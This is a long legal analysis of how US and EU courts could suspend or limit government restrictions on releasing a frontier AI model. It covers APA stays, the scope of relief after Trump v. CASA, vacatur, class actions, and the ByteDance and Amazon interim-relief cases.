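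Both trial and appeals courts can grant limited stays. Section 705 limits stays to what is necessary, which suggests that a judge should prefer a narrow order when one is enough. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Trump v. International Refugee Assistance Project* (2017), when it let a travel ban take effect except for people with a genuine relationship to a person or organization in the United States. Within weeks, lower courts were deciding whether that exception covered grandparents.

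A stay for "vetted customers" could cause the same trouble, because somebody would have to decide who qualifies. A judge may also think that inventing a vetting system is the agency's job. D should therefore propose limiting the stay to a group that is already defined, such as the customers who had signed contracts for M before the finding.

An undertaking is a promise to the court. D could promise to keep M on its own servers, not to publish the weights, to protect them to a stated standard, and to shut M off within an hour if the court ends the stay. Section 705 lets the court attach whatever conditions are required to a stay, and courts have long attached conditions to injunctions too. Bray cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that made an oil company's injunction conditional on the company pursuing its case quickly. D would lose the stay if it refused a condition, so a judge can obtain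 promises that no statute requires.

If the judge writes D's promise not to publish into the order, D can be held in contempt for breaking it. Contempt is a serious threat to a company but would not deter a thief, so the judge should look as closely at D's security as at its promise.

**Monitoring.** The court can require D to keep logs, report misuse to the agency and pay for an outside monitor. A district court can supervise this better because it can hear witnesses and appoint its own expert. A court of appeals would more likely tell D to report to the agency and let the agency return to court if something went wrong.

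Bray wants judges to put time limits on interim orders more often and to ask the parties for milestones at which to reconsider them. A judge could stay the ban on M for 30 days and extend the stay only after seeing the logs. But a month without a disaster would prove little, because even a 1 in 100 monthly chance of disaster would leave 99 months in 100 without one. The judge would learn more from evidence of near misses, such as how often users got past M's safeguards and what they then asked it to do.

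Part of Rule 65, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*, lets a district judge speed up review by combining the preliminary injunction hearing with the trial. This suits a case that depends mainly on the agency's record, since there may be few witnesses. A court of appeals can shorten the time for briefs and set an early argument.

If D's losses build up evenly, deciding the case in one month instead of four would cut the expected cost of a wrong refusal from $0.6 billion to $0.15 billion. If the danger also builds up evenly, the cost of a wrong stay falls by the same proportion, so a faster decision favors neither side. But if D plans to publish the weights on the first day of a stay, only the cost of a wrong refusal falls, and a fast schedule becomes a reason to refuse the stay. A fast schedule does not guarantee a fast ruling, as Anthropic found in Washington.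 D could ask the judge to provide for automatic reconsideration of a refusal if the court has not decided the case within, say, 60 days.

Rule 65(c) requires a party that wins a preliminary injunction to provide security, usually a bond, for the costs and damages of anyone the court has wrongly restrained. Bray explains that a harm the bond would cover should not count in the comparison, because it is no longer irreparable. He adds that courts often disregard the requirement. The bond can also be very small, as in Anthropic's case, where it was $100. The rule does not mention stays, but section 705 and the appellate rules let a court make a stay conditional on security.

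A bond would barely reduce the danger in D's case. It protects only the parties, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be parties. It also caps what the parties could claim, as Posner said of the distributor's $5 million bond, and no company could provide a bond for $1 trillion.

Security could still change how D behaves. Brooks and Schwartz argue in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* that people who are unsure of their legal rights tend to count all the benefits of their conduct but discount the harm to others. D might do the same when deciding how widely to sell M. Bray notes that a court can accept a promise to pay damages in place of a bond. If D promised to pay for any harm M caused during the stay, it would have more reason to choose its customers carefully. The promise would be less effective against the worst outcomes, because D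 could not pay more than it owns.

In some private cases, a defendant has avoided an injunction by posting a bond to cover the plaintiff's losses. If the agency could promise to repay D's $2 billion should the ban prove unlawful, D's lost sales would not be irreparable harm, and the judge could safely refuse the stay. But officials cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, and the court cannot make them do so.

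## Who is protected: one developer or everyone

A court that suspends a capability determination must also decide whom the suspension protects. The finding about M concerns one company, but it applies a threshold that also binds D's competitors. Since 2025, federal judges have generally been unable to issue injunctions that protect anyone who did not sue. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same limit applies to stays and vacatur under the APA, so the type of order D requests could determine whether its competitors benefit.

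### What *Trump v. CASA* decided

A universal injunction bars the government from applying a policy to anyone. In early 2025, three district judges issued such injunctions against an order by President Trump that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions to the individuals, groups and states that had sued, but did not ask it to decide whether the order was lawful.

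On June 27, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government, six to three, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* Justice Barrett reasoned that judges get their general power to issue injunctions from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which covers only remedies resembling those that courts of equity granted at the time. English judges of that period protected the parties before them, and she found no universal injunctions in the United States in the 18th or 19th century either. She concluded that the three injunctions probably exceeded what Congress had authorized.

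A judge can still give a plaintiff complete relief, even if other people benefit. Barrett's example was someone who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The court can help the plaintiff only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which also helps everyone else on the street. The citizenship order was different, because a court could protect one pregnant woman's child without protecting anyone else's.

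The states had a stronger argument for broad relief. Children move between states, so under a narrower injunction the states would have had to check parents' immigration status before paying some benefits. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether this justified broad relief, and the Ninth Circuit later upheld a universal injunction on this ground. But complete relief is the most a judge may grant, and a judge may give less.

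Barrett expressly left open whether the APA lets courts vacate agency actions, and she treated class actions as a legitimate way to protect a large group. Less than two weeks after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire issued an injunction against the citizenship order for a class of all the affected infants. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional in that case, *Trump v. Barbara*, in June 2026.

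The Congressional Research Service counted 34 nationwide injunctions, its term for universal ones, against the second Trump administration before *CASA*. It then checked what had happened to them a year later:

| Status on June 27, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in force nationwide | 14 |
| Became an injunction for a certified class | 3 |
| Narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Suspended by a higher court | 2 |
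| Cancelled by a court | 5 |
| Replaced by vacatur of the agency's action | 2 |
| Supreme Court struck down the policy itself | 1 |
| Case dropped | 5 |

*CASA* caused few of these changes directly. Only one of the five cancellations relied on it, and only in part. Judges issued fewer new injunctions, 16 in the year after the decision compared with 34 in the roughly five months before it. But the President also issued fewer executive orders, 104 compared with 164, so judges had fewer orders to block.

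The count excludes stays and vacatur issued without an injunction, and injunctions for already certified classes. It therefore cannot show how many challengers switched to those remedies after *CASA*. These remedies matter more to D than universal injunctions do, because D would be challenging an agency under the APA.

### What it means to "set aside" an agency's action

Section 706 of the APA directs a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency action that breaks the law. Courts have long read this to mean they should cancel the action for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) estimates that they have probably done so tens of thousands of times.

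The Justice Department has officially held since 2018, under presidents of both parties, that setting aside a rule means only ignoring it when deciding the rights of the people who sued, much as a court would ignore an unconstitutional statute. The remedy would then come from section 703, which mentions injunctions and declarations of what the law is. After *CASA*, those injunctions would usually protect only the plaintiffs. The department also argues that vacatur encourages challengers to look for a friendly judge and stops other courts from considering the same question.

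The government made this argument to the Supreme Court in 2022 in *United States v. Texas*, a challenge by two states to guidelines on which immigrants to arrest. Chief Justice Roberts called the argument "fairly radical." The Court decided in 2023 that the states had no right to sue, so it did not need to interpret section 706. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, wrote separately that he doubted the APA authorized vacatur. He found it odd that Congress would create such a powerful remedy in a section about how courts should review agencies, when another section already dealt with remedies.

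Justice Kavanaugh defended vacatur in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024). A truck stop in North Dakota challenged a rule capping the fees that banks could charge merchants for debit card payments, because it thought the cap was too high. The rule regulated banks, so an order forbidding the government to enforce it against the truck stop would not have helped. Kavanaugh argued that plaintiffs in this position need vacatur to get any remedy.

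Legal scholars disagree about when courts began vacating rules. John Harrison argued in 2023 that vacatur of rules was unknown when Congress passed the APA in 1946 and for at least two decades afterward, though he allowed that it might be a justifiable innovation. Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, points to a 1954 Supreme Court decision that upheld an order vacating new rules on radio and television giveaway shows. The decision is a good counterexample to Harrison's timing, but it is less useful for showing that vacatur protected people who had not sued, because ABC, NBC and CBS were all challengers.

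Sohoni also thinks *CASA* unintentionally helps the case for vacatur. The dissent objected that a strict historical test would rule out *Ex parte Young* (1908), which lets courts stop officials from enforcing unconstitutional laws. Barrett defended *Young* by citing cases from 1824 to 1873, decades after the Judiciary Act. Sohoni argues that if later practice helps explain that statute, it should also help explain the APA, and courts were vacating rules for everyone by the 1960s. Her argument is persuasive on consistency, but the Supreme Court said in 2024 that section 706 codified the judicial practice of its time, so the government can still insist on examples from before 1946.

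The justices' recent votes may matter more than the history. In August 2025, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Court left in place an order vacating guidance on research grants but suspended the part that had restored the grants. Barrett, who had joined Gorsuch in doubting the remedy two years earlier, wrote that a district court may vacate guidance that violates the APA. Four other justices also supported the vacatur. Kavanaugh would have sided with the government in that case, but his opinion in *Corner Post* suggests he would be a sixth vote for vacatur in general. None of this is a holding, but it makes the Court unlikely to abandon the remedy soon.

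### Whether a stay under section 705 covers everyone

In *Career Colleges and Schools of Texas v. Department of Education* (2024), an association of colleges challenged a rule on cancelling the loans of students whom colleges had misled. As interim relief, the Fifth Circuit ordered the rule postponed for everyone, reasoning that the text of sections 705 and 706 does not limit relief to the parties. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in August 2025 without ruling on it.

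Lower courts have mostly kept to this view since *CASA*. In *City of Columbus v. Kennedy* (2025), a federal judge in Maryland held that the limit on universal injunctions does not apply to APA cases. The Ninth Circuit thought postponing the end of protected status for only some Venezuelans would be unworkable, because the statute gives that status to a whole country's nationals. The Fifth Circuit returned to the issue in *Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration* (Duncan 2026), when it suspended the federal rule that let doctors prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone remotely. It accepted that the stay would apply nationwide and saw no conflict with *CASA*.

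Thirteen days later, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended Duncan's order without giving reasons. The government would therefore be guessing if it cited the suspension as a sign that nationwide stays go too far. One drug maker argued in its application that the state had no right to sue over the cost of treating patients, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. Thomas and Alito dissented, and neither discussed the scope of the stay.

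The government has a better argument in the text of section 705, which lets a court act only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury." Section 706 has no similar phrase. If D is the only company that has proved such an injury, a judge could reasonably conclude that a stay for D alone is enough. The Fifth Circuit gives this phrase too little weight.

The Supreme Court's orders support either approach. It stayed the Clean Power Plan and the vaccine rule for large employers as a whole, but in *Ohio v. EPA* it stayed the ozone plan only for the companies and states that had asked. A judge who has doubts about a universal stay can therefore grant a narrower one without deciding whether the APA permits more.

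### An order about model M alone

The debate over vacatur hardly matters if D challenges only the finding about M, because vacatur reaches exactly as far as the action the court cancels. The Congressional Research Service contrasts a student loan rule that affects millions of people with a permit that affects only the applicant, and the finding about M is like the permit. An injunction would work almost as well, because D could release M once the agency could not enforce the ban against it. D's customers would also benefit, just as a whole street benefits when a court orders a noisy neighbor to be quiet.

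But other companies may help deliver M. Suppose the ban also forbids cloud companies to host M. If the judge's order protected only D from enforcement, a cloud company might refuse to run M for fear of penalties. D could argue that its relief is incomplete unless the order also protects its suppliers. That argument should succeed for the companies D needs. It would be weaker for a company that had built its own product from a copy of M, because D could sell M without that company's help.

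Anthropic was in a similar position, because the judge could protect it only by freeing military contractors from Hegseth's ban. D could avoid much of this difficulty with a stay, which would suspend the finding that all the penalties depend on.

D might not be able to get a stay if the President restricted M himself, because the APA does not apply to the President's own actions. D would then have to seek an injunction against the officials carrying out his order, or challenge what their agencies did under it. It should also sue every agency that might enforce the order. Judge Lin ruled against Anthropic on one APA claim concerning five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had taken final action.

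### A threshold that covers every developer

Now suppose D challenges the rule that set the threshold. The agency has banned the release of any model that completes more than 60 percent of its research tasks, and D says the agency should have invited public comment first. If the judge agrees that D is likely to win, an injunction could stop the agency from applying the rule to D but would leave every other developer bound by it. Extending the injunction to D's rivals would not make D's relief more complete. The Congressional Research Service describes the same result for a single bank that defeats a rule on how much capital all banks must hold.

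A stay or vacatur of the rule could free everyone from it. There is good reason to allow this when the error isn't specific to D. If the agency skipped public comment, the rule is just as unlawful for D's rivals, and some courts have suggested that procedural violations call for universal relief for this reason. It would also be strange for an agency to reopen a rule for public comment while treating it as settled law for everyone except D.

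At the interim stage, though, a universal stay is risky. The judge will have seen evidence about M and D's safeguards, but perhaps nothing about a rival that plans to publish its model's weights. If D and four rivals each have a banned model, and each release would add about the same danger, a stay for all five would add about five times as much danger as a stay for D alone. A universal stay would also spare the rivals lost sales, but they have not shown the judge how much they are losing. D also cannot make promises to the court about the rivals' security or monitoring.

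The judge should therefore start with a conditional stay for D alone and let other developers apply for the same terms. This would be sensible even if the Supreme Court confirmed that section 705 permits universal stays. The case for broader relief is stronger at final judgment, when the court has concluded that the rule is unlawful and the agency has had months to prepare a replacement.

The argument for narrow relief weakens if suspending the rule for everyone would do little harm. For instance, pausing every developer's duty to publish technical details would not put any dangerous model on the market.

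Congress can reduce the problem by sending challenges to the courts of appeals. When several companies petition different courts within ten days of an agency's order, a federal panel picks one court at random to hear all the cases. In 2021, the Fifth Circuit stayed the vaccine rule before the panel picked the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the stay. The Supreme Court then blocked the rule again. If developers challenged a threshold within ten days, one court could consider each company's circumstances and decide whether to give them all the same relief.

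### When only one rival wins a stay

Suppose the judge exempts D from the threshold, but its closest rival, Developer R, stays bound by it. D can sell M, while R must keep a similar model off the market. To get the same exemption, R must file its own suit, and the agency can repeat every argument it lost against D. In a dispute between private companies, a court will sometimes stop a party that has lost an issue from arguing it again against a new opponent, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that this rule does not apply to the federal government.

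R could copy D's legal arguments and would probably find it easier than D did to prove irreparable harm, because R could name the competitor and show which customers had moved, while D could only predict that customers would leave. If an appeals court had ruled for D in a published decision, trial judges in the same region would have to follow its legal conclusions, but a district judge's ruling for D would bind nobody else.

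R could still lose, or could win too late. If its case took two months, D could use that time to sign R's customers to long contracts. R might do better to ask to join D's case before the judge rules. The judge can also help other developers by announcing the decision a week or two before the stay takes effect, so that they have time to file. D would lose some sales while it waited, but the agency would also have time to appeal.

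The agency could solve the problem by using its own power under section 705 to postpone the threshold for R. It has reason to do so if the court found a legal error that affects both companies equally, but good reason to refuse if D won by promising safeguards that R lacks.

Narrow relief can also give the government a reason not to appeal. The agency might accept that it cannot enforce the threshold against D and keep enforcing it against smaller developers that cannot afford to sue. The Congressional Research Service describes this concern in its report on *CASA*. It is most serious for plainly unlawful policies, because the government would lose every case, and a challenger who has won has no reason to appeal. Rich companies can probably each afford a lawsuit, so the danger is greater if the threshold also covers universities and start-ups.

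### Whether a few developers could form a class

A class action lets one or more plaintiffs represent a larger group, so an injunction can protect people who never came to court. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the class must be so large that joining every member individually would be impracticable. Its members must share questions of law or fact, and the representatives must have typical claims and adequately protect the other members' interests.

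The leading AI developers would fail Rule 23's first requirement. Six companies made the September accord with the White House, and all of them could sign a single complaint. The rule sets no minimum class size, but the Supreme Court observed in *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980) that 15 people would be too few, based on cases where courts had refused to certify a class.

They might have trouble with the other requirements too. A claim that the agency skipped public comment would be the same for everyone, but a claim that it tested M badly would not be typical of the claims of a company whose model it tested well. D would also be a doubtful representative for R, because in settlement talks it might gladly accept terms that let it release M but kept R's model off the market.

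There are so few developers that they do not need a class action. They could sue together, or a trade association could sue for its members. In *CASA*, the government objected to relief for members whom an association had not identified, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the objection was valid. An association of six developers could avoid it by naming them all.

A class would be more useful to smaller companies. If the threshold covered 300 firms that adapt open models for their own products, one of them could represent the rest. Similarly, if several thousand businesses had signed contracts for M, one could represent the others. An injunction for those customers could let D supply them even if D had not sued, though the agency would argue that the statute was not meant to protect customers. A defeat at final judgment binds every member of a class, so a developer with an unusually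 strong case might prefer to sue alone.

Judges can take months to decide whether to certify a class, and a developer may need protection within days. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court protected a proposed class of detainees whom the government was about to deport, saying that courts "may issue temporary relief to a putative class." Sohoni reads *CASA* as leaving that power intact. The Eighth Circuit was stricter in *Tincher v. Noem* (January 2026), a case about the treatment of people who protested against or recorded immigration officers. It thought that an injunction protecting such a broad group before certification was effectively a universal injunction.

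The two decisions can be reconciled, since the detainees in *A.A.R.P.* belonged to a defined group facing immediate and irreversible harm. The 300 firms would also form a clearly defined group, but losing four months' sales is much less drastic than deportation. Alito also warned in *CASA* that universal injunctions could "return from the grave" if judges certified nationwide classes carelessly. The firms should therefore ask the judge to rule on class certification, at least provisionally, along with the injunction.

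### When a state or nonprofit sues

A state might sue because it thinks the agency was too lenient. Suppose the agency tested M and cleared it for release, and the state says the testers ignored evidence that M can help attack hospital networks. A court could not protect that state's hospitals alone, because a customer anywhere could use M against them. As with the noisy neighbor, complete relief for the state would require stopping M's release everywhere, so even an injunction could have a nationwide effect under *CASA*.

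Whether a stay would help depends on the statute. If developers need the agency's clearance before they release a model, suspending the clearance brings back the ban. If they need no clearance and the agency has decided not to restrict M, there is nothing to suspend. The state would have to ask for an order forcing the agency to act, which is much harder to win.

The mifepristone case shows how such a suit can work. Louisiana challenged a rule that had removed a safeguard, the requirement to obtain the drug in person. Duncan accepted two kinds of injury: remote prescribing undermined the state's abortion ban, and Medicaid had paid $92,000 for two women's emergency care. Suspending the new rule brought back the old one nationwide. A state worried about M would need equally concrete evidence. It would have a strong case if an earlier model had already helped someone attack the state's computers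 and M could do the same better.

A nonprofit would have more difficulty establishing its right to sue. The Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to mifepristone in 2024 because the doctors who brought it could not show that the drug's wider availability would harm them. It also said that an organization cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a policy. A group that fears M would therefore need a member who faces a specific injury, such as a hospital that attackers had already tried to hack with a similar model.

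D would have to defend the clearance in such a case, possibly without the agency's help. Mifepristone's manufacturers joined Louisiana's case to protect their sales. The Food and Drug Administration had admitted that it gave the safety question too little thought, and it took no position when the manufacturers went to the Supreme Court, but the manufacturers still won. Alito objected that they had barely tried to show irreparable harm and that lost sales should count only if they threaten a company's existence. The majority must have thought the manufacturers had shown enough harm. That is mildly encouraging for D, but the order is weak support because the majority gave no reasons.

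A state could also sue on D's side, perhaps because the ban on M would reduce its tax revenue, but that suit would probably fail. The Supreme Court cautioned in *United States v. Texas* that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that a state's right to sue is harder to establish when it rests on such effects. A state university that had paid for access to M would be a better plaintiff.

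### When the court leaves an unlawful finding in force

Even if D wins its case, a remand without vacatur would leave the ban in force. In *Allied-Signal, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a uranium processor challenged the annual fees the Commission charged it. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Commission had not explained the fees properly but did not cancel them. It considered how serious the errors were, including how likely it was that the agency had made the wrong choice, and how disruptive it would be to cancel a decision that the agency might soon restore. The Commission could perhaps supply a better explanation, and if the court had canceled the fees in the meantime, the Commission would have had to refund money that it might never recover.

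Some lawyers think remand without vacatur violates section 706, under which courts "shall" set aside unlawful actions. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, but lower courts generally accept the practice in limited circumstances. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental decision in force because cancelling it could have led to blackouts.

The *Allied-Signal* test could work against D. Suppose the court finds that the agency never explained why it gave M 20 attempts at each task. The agency might be able to explain that in two pages. If it also has credible evidence that M could help someone build a weapon, vacatur could be far more disruptive than a refund of fees, because D might publish the weights before the agency finished its explanation. D should therefore propose a less disruptive remedy. The court could vacate the ban but keep the security and reporting duties,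 or delay the vacatur for 30 days so that the agency has time to make a proper decision.

The D.C. Circuit has used remand without vacatur for official designations too. In 2001 it held that the State Department should have given an Iranian opposition group notice and a chance to respond before designating it a terrorist organization, but left the designation in force. It did the same in 2010 for the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which had not seen the unclassified evidence against it in time to reply. The State Department did not remove that group from its list until September 2012, after the court set a deadline, and a similar two-year delay would make D's victory worthless.

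In August 2026 the government asked Judge Lin to follow the same course with Anthropic's supply chain designation. She refused in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The D.C. Circuit had recently remanded another designation without vacating it, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for vehicles. Lin distinguished *Hesai* and the two Iranian cases because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in them. Anthropic had shown that the designation violated the substance of the statute and that Hegseth had no authority to impose his ban on contractors, errors that more explanation from the Department could not cure.

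She also found no evidence that vacatur would cause harm. Her preliminary injunction had blocked the designation for more than five months, and the government could not identify any damage to national security in that time. She refused to delay the final order by seven days for the same reason. An early win can therefore help a company keep its protection at the end of a case. D would benefit less from this than Anthropic did, because several months without an incident while M was on the market would be weak evidence about a small risk of catastrophe.

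The government also argued that Lin could not order both vacatur and an injunction. It relied on *Monsanto v. Geertson*, the 2010 case about genetically engineered alfalfa. The trial judge had vacated the decision that let farmers plant the crop freely and had also enjoined nearly all new planting. The Supreme Court reversed the injunction and said that a court should not add an injunction if vacatur is enough to repair the plaintiff's injury.

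Lin did not decide whether *Monsanto* applied, because Anthropic needed both remedies. Vacating the Department's actions would not stop other agencies from following the President's order to abandon Claude or prevent new retaliation. D would usually have a weaker claim to an injunction. Once a court vacated the finding about M, the ban would end too, and D would need an injunction only if it could show that the agency was likely to ignore the ruling or punish D in another way.

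These final remedies also affect the request for a stay. The agency can argue that it makes no sense to suspend the finding now if the court would probably leave it in force even after D won. This argument is strongest against a purely procedural claim, so D should also argue, if it can, that the statute does not cover M at all.

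## How the European Union decides whether to suspend a designation

Under the European Union's AI Act, the most capable general-purpose AI models are classified as posing "systemic risk" once they cross a threshold, and their developers take on extra duties. No reported court case had tested such a classification by early December 2026. But Amazon and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had asked EU courts to suspend designations under two other digital laws. The courts refused ByteDance's request, and Amazon won a partial suspension but lost it on appeal.

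### How the AI Act classifies a model

A model can enter the class in two ways, according to the text of the Act reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*. It may have "high impact capabilities," which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Or the European Commission, the EU's executive, may decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to meet the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual computer calculations).

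This computing threshold is easy to check. The Act's *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers reserve computing power before training begins, so they can often tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold. But the threshold measures only the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do.

The European Commission's official copy of *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer that learns its model will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. With that notice, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer fails to substantiate the argument, the Commission must reject it, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

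The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It then applies a longer list of criteria, such as the model's size, test results and number of users. D could ask the Commission to reassess such a designation after six months, but only for reasons that had arisen since the decision.

Classification requires D to evaluate M, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect M against theft. It does not ban M's release. A ban like the one D faces in the United States would require a separate decision. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

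The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission's copy, current to July 27, shows no change to Article 52. The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement by asking developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about models in the systemic-risk class, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter urging the EU to verify what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they use.

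The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31. That designation depends on the number of users, not on a finding about what the model can do. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

### The conditions for a suspension

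D would normally have a little over two months to challenge a Commission decision in the General Court in Luxembourg, so it could not wait for a reassessment before deciding whether to sue. Suing does not suspend the decision, because EU courts presume that the institutions act lawfully. D can ask the court's president for a suspension or another interim order under Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. D must show a plausible legal case and urgency, and the president will usually also weigh the competing interests.

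To show a plausible case, D needs at least one argument that raises a serious legal question whose answer is not obvious. This standard is much lower than the likely success that American judges usually require, and is close to the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" test.

Urgency is harder to show. D needs detailed documents proving that it will probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The president can consider the conditions in any order and refuse the request as soon as D fails one of them.

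The president can also order a short suspension before the Commission responds, much like an American administrative stay. Amazon obtained one 22 days after it asked, and the suspension lasted two months.

### Why lost revenue rarely counts as urgent

In the United States, D's lost sales can count as irreparable because the government will not pay for them. In the EU, companies can sue the institutions for damages under the treaties, so judges generally assume that money can repair a financial loss later. D's $2 billion loss would normally not count as irreparable there, even if D could prove all of it.

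A financial loss can still be irreparable if it threatens the company's survival before judgment, or if nobody will be able to calculate it afterward. A substantial loss of market share can also count, but judges consider the size of the company and of the group it belongs to. The company must also show that structural or legal obstacles would prevent it from winning back much of what it lost. D would struggle to show this if its customers could return to M as easily as they had left.

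Damages are harder to obtain than this reasoning implies. A company must prove that the institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law and that the breach directly caused the loss. Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, claimed about €1.66 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked its purchase of a rival, Legrand. In 2009 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited Schneider's compensation to its expenses from the renewed merger review.

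EU judges know that a later claim for compensation may fail, but they do not accept that uncertainty as a reason for interim relief. D could therefore be refused a suspension because compensation was theoretically available. It could then win its case and, as in the United States, still go uncompensated.

### ByteDance's request

The Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers," large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. The Commission designated ByteDance in September 2023 because it met the numerical thresholds and had not shown that TikTok was an exception. Its duties would begin on March 6, 2024. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend some of them.

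On February 9, 2024, Marc van der Woude, President of the EU General Court, refused without a hearing to suspend ByteDance's designation (*Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*). ByteDance had said that it would have to reveal how it profiled TikTok's users. Van der Woude pointed out that it had to give the full description only to officials, who were bound to secrecy. ByteDance would write the public summary itself and could leave out its business secrets.

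ByteDance also feared that limits on combining personal data would keep it out of a new market, which the published order does not name. It called the potential harm "existential." But the law allowed ByteDance to combine data if users consented, and it had no evidence of how many would refuse. It provided almost no financial figures and claimed that nobody could quantify the harm, although it had given the court an estimate.

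Van der Woude added that ByteDance had not asked the Commission to suspend the data rules, as a gatekeeper can if exceptional circumstances endanger its business in the EU. Because he found no urgency, he did not consider whether the designation was lawful or weigh the competing interests.

### Amazon's request

Amazon came closer to success because one of its duties was to publish information. In April 2023 the Commission designated its store a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, which applies extra rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon would have to offer recommendations that did not rely on profiling and publish a searchable database of its advertisements, including how advertisers had targeted each one and how many people it had reached.

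In September 2023, Van der Woude refused to suspend the rule on recommendations but suspended Amazon's duty to publish the database. Amazon still had to compile it. The Commission appealed.

In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), Vice-President Lars Bay Larsen of the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the suspension because Van der Woude had relied on a submission from Amazon without letting the Commission reply. Bay Larsen then decided Amazon's request himself.

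He accepted that Amazon had a plausible case. The database might reveal confidential information, and whether that violated the company's fundamental rights was a difficult question without clear precedents. He also found the request urgent, because Amazon's loss couldn't be calculated without knowing everyone who would read the database and how they would use it. But he rejected the claim about market share, because Amazon's expert had only suggested that sellers might not return.

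Amazon lost on the balance of interests. Bay Larsen gave several reasons:

- Publication did not threaten Amazon's existence or long-term development, and advertising brought in only 7 percent of its revenue.
- Winning the main case would still help Amazon, because it could stop adding new information to the database.
- A suspension might delay the law's aims for years, leaving risks to users' fundamental rights in place.
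- Amazon would escape a duty that comparable platforms had to obey.

The third reason matters most for D. Bay Larsen acknowledged the Commission had not shown that a suspension would permanently prevent the law from achieving its aims. He still gave great weight to the delay it would cause, because the legislature had decided that very large platforms posed special risks and he thought an interim judge should not second-guess that decision. The American government makes a similar argument when a court blocks one of its policies.

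### How the main cases ended

| | ByteDance | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Request for suspension | November 20, 2023 | July 6, 2023 |
| Interim result | Refused February 9, 2024 | Partly granted September 27, 2023; reversed March 27, 2024 |
| General Court's final judgment | Company lost, July 17, 2024 | Company lost, November 19, 2025 |
| Time from lawsuit to judgment | 8 months | 28 months |

The General Court had agreed to hear ByteDance's case on a faster schedule. D should ask for the same treatment, because even eight months might be longer than M's commercial life. The case might continue even after M is replaced. When the court ruled on another platform's designation in October 2026, it found that the company still had an interest in the outcome, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

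Amazon said it would appeal its defeat, Reuters reported in *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025). ByteDance's appeal reached a panel of 15 judges in May 2026. Foo (2026) reports in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* that the company's lawyer argued TikTok had not locked in its users, since 70 to 80 percent of them also used other platforms.

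The appeal also concerns how much evidence a company needs to rebut a presumption based on a threshold. In its 2024 judgment in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*, the General Court required arguments that cast doubt on the presumption with a high degree of plausibility. On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended keeping that standard and dismissing the appeal. He also said that a company must submit all its evidence with its original notice. His opinion does not bind the judges. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) criticizes the standard as much harder on companies than ordinary competition law.

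The AI Act also calls for "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, to be submitted with the notice. D should prepare its tests of M before it notifies the Commission, because a court might refuse to consider later tests.

### What D could expect in Luxembourg

A request to suspend the classification alone would probably fail for lack of urgency, because the duties would cost D money and most of the sensitive information would go to the Commission in confidence. Amazon showed irreparable harm only because it had to publish business information. The Commission publishes a list of models in the systemic-risk class, but it must protect trade secrets when doing so.

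If M is in the class because of the computing threshold, a suspension might not help D. Suppose the Commission rejects D's argument that M is an exception. Suspending that rejection would leave the presumption in place, just as an American stay of a license refusal does not grant the license. D would need an order treating M as exempt until judgment, which is a much larger request. A suspension would be more useful if the Commission had designated M by its own decision.

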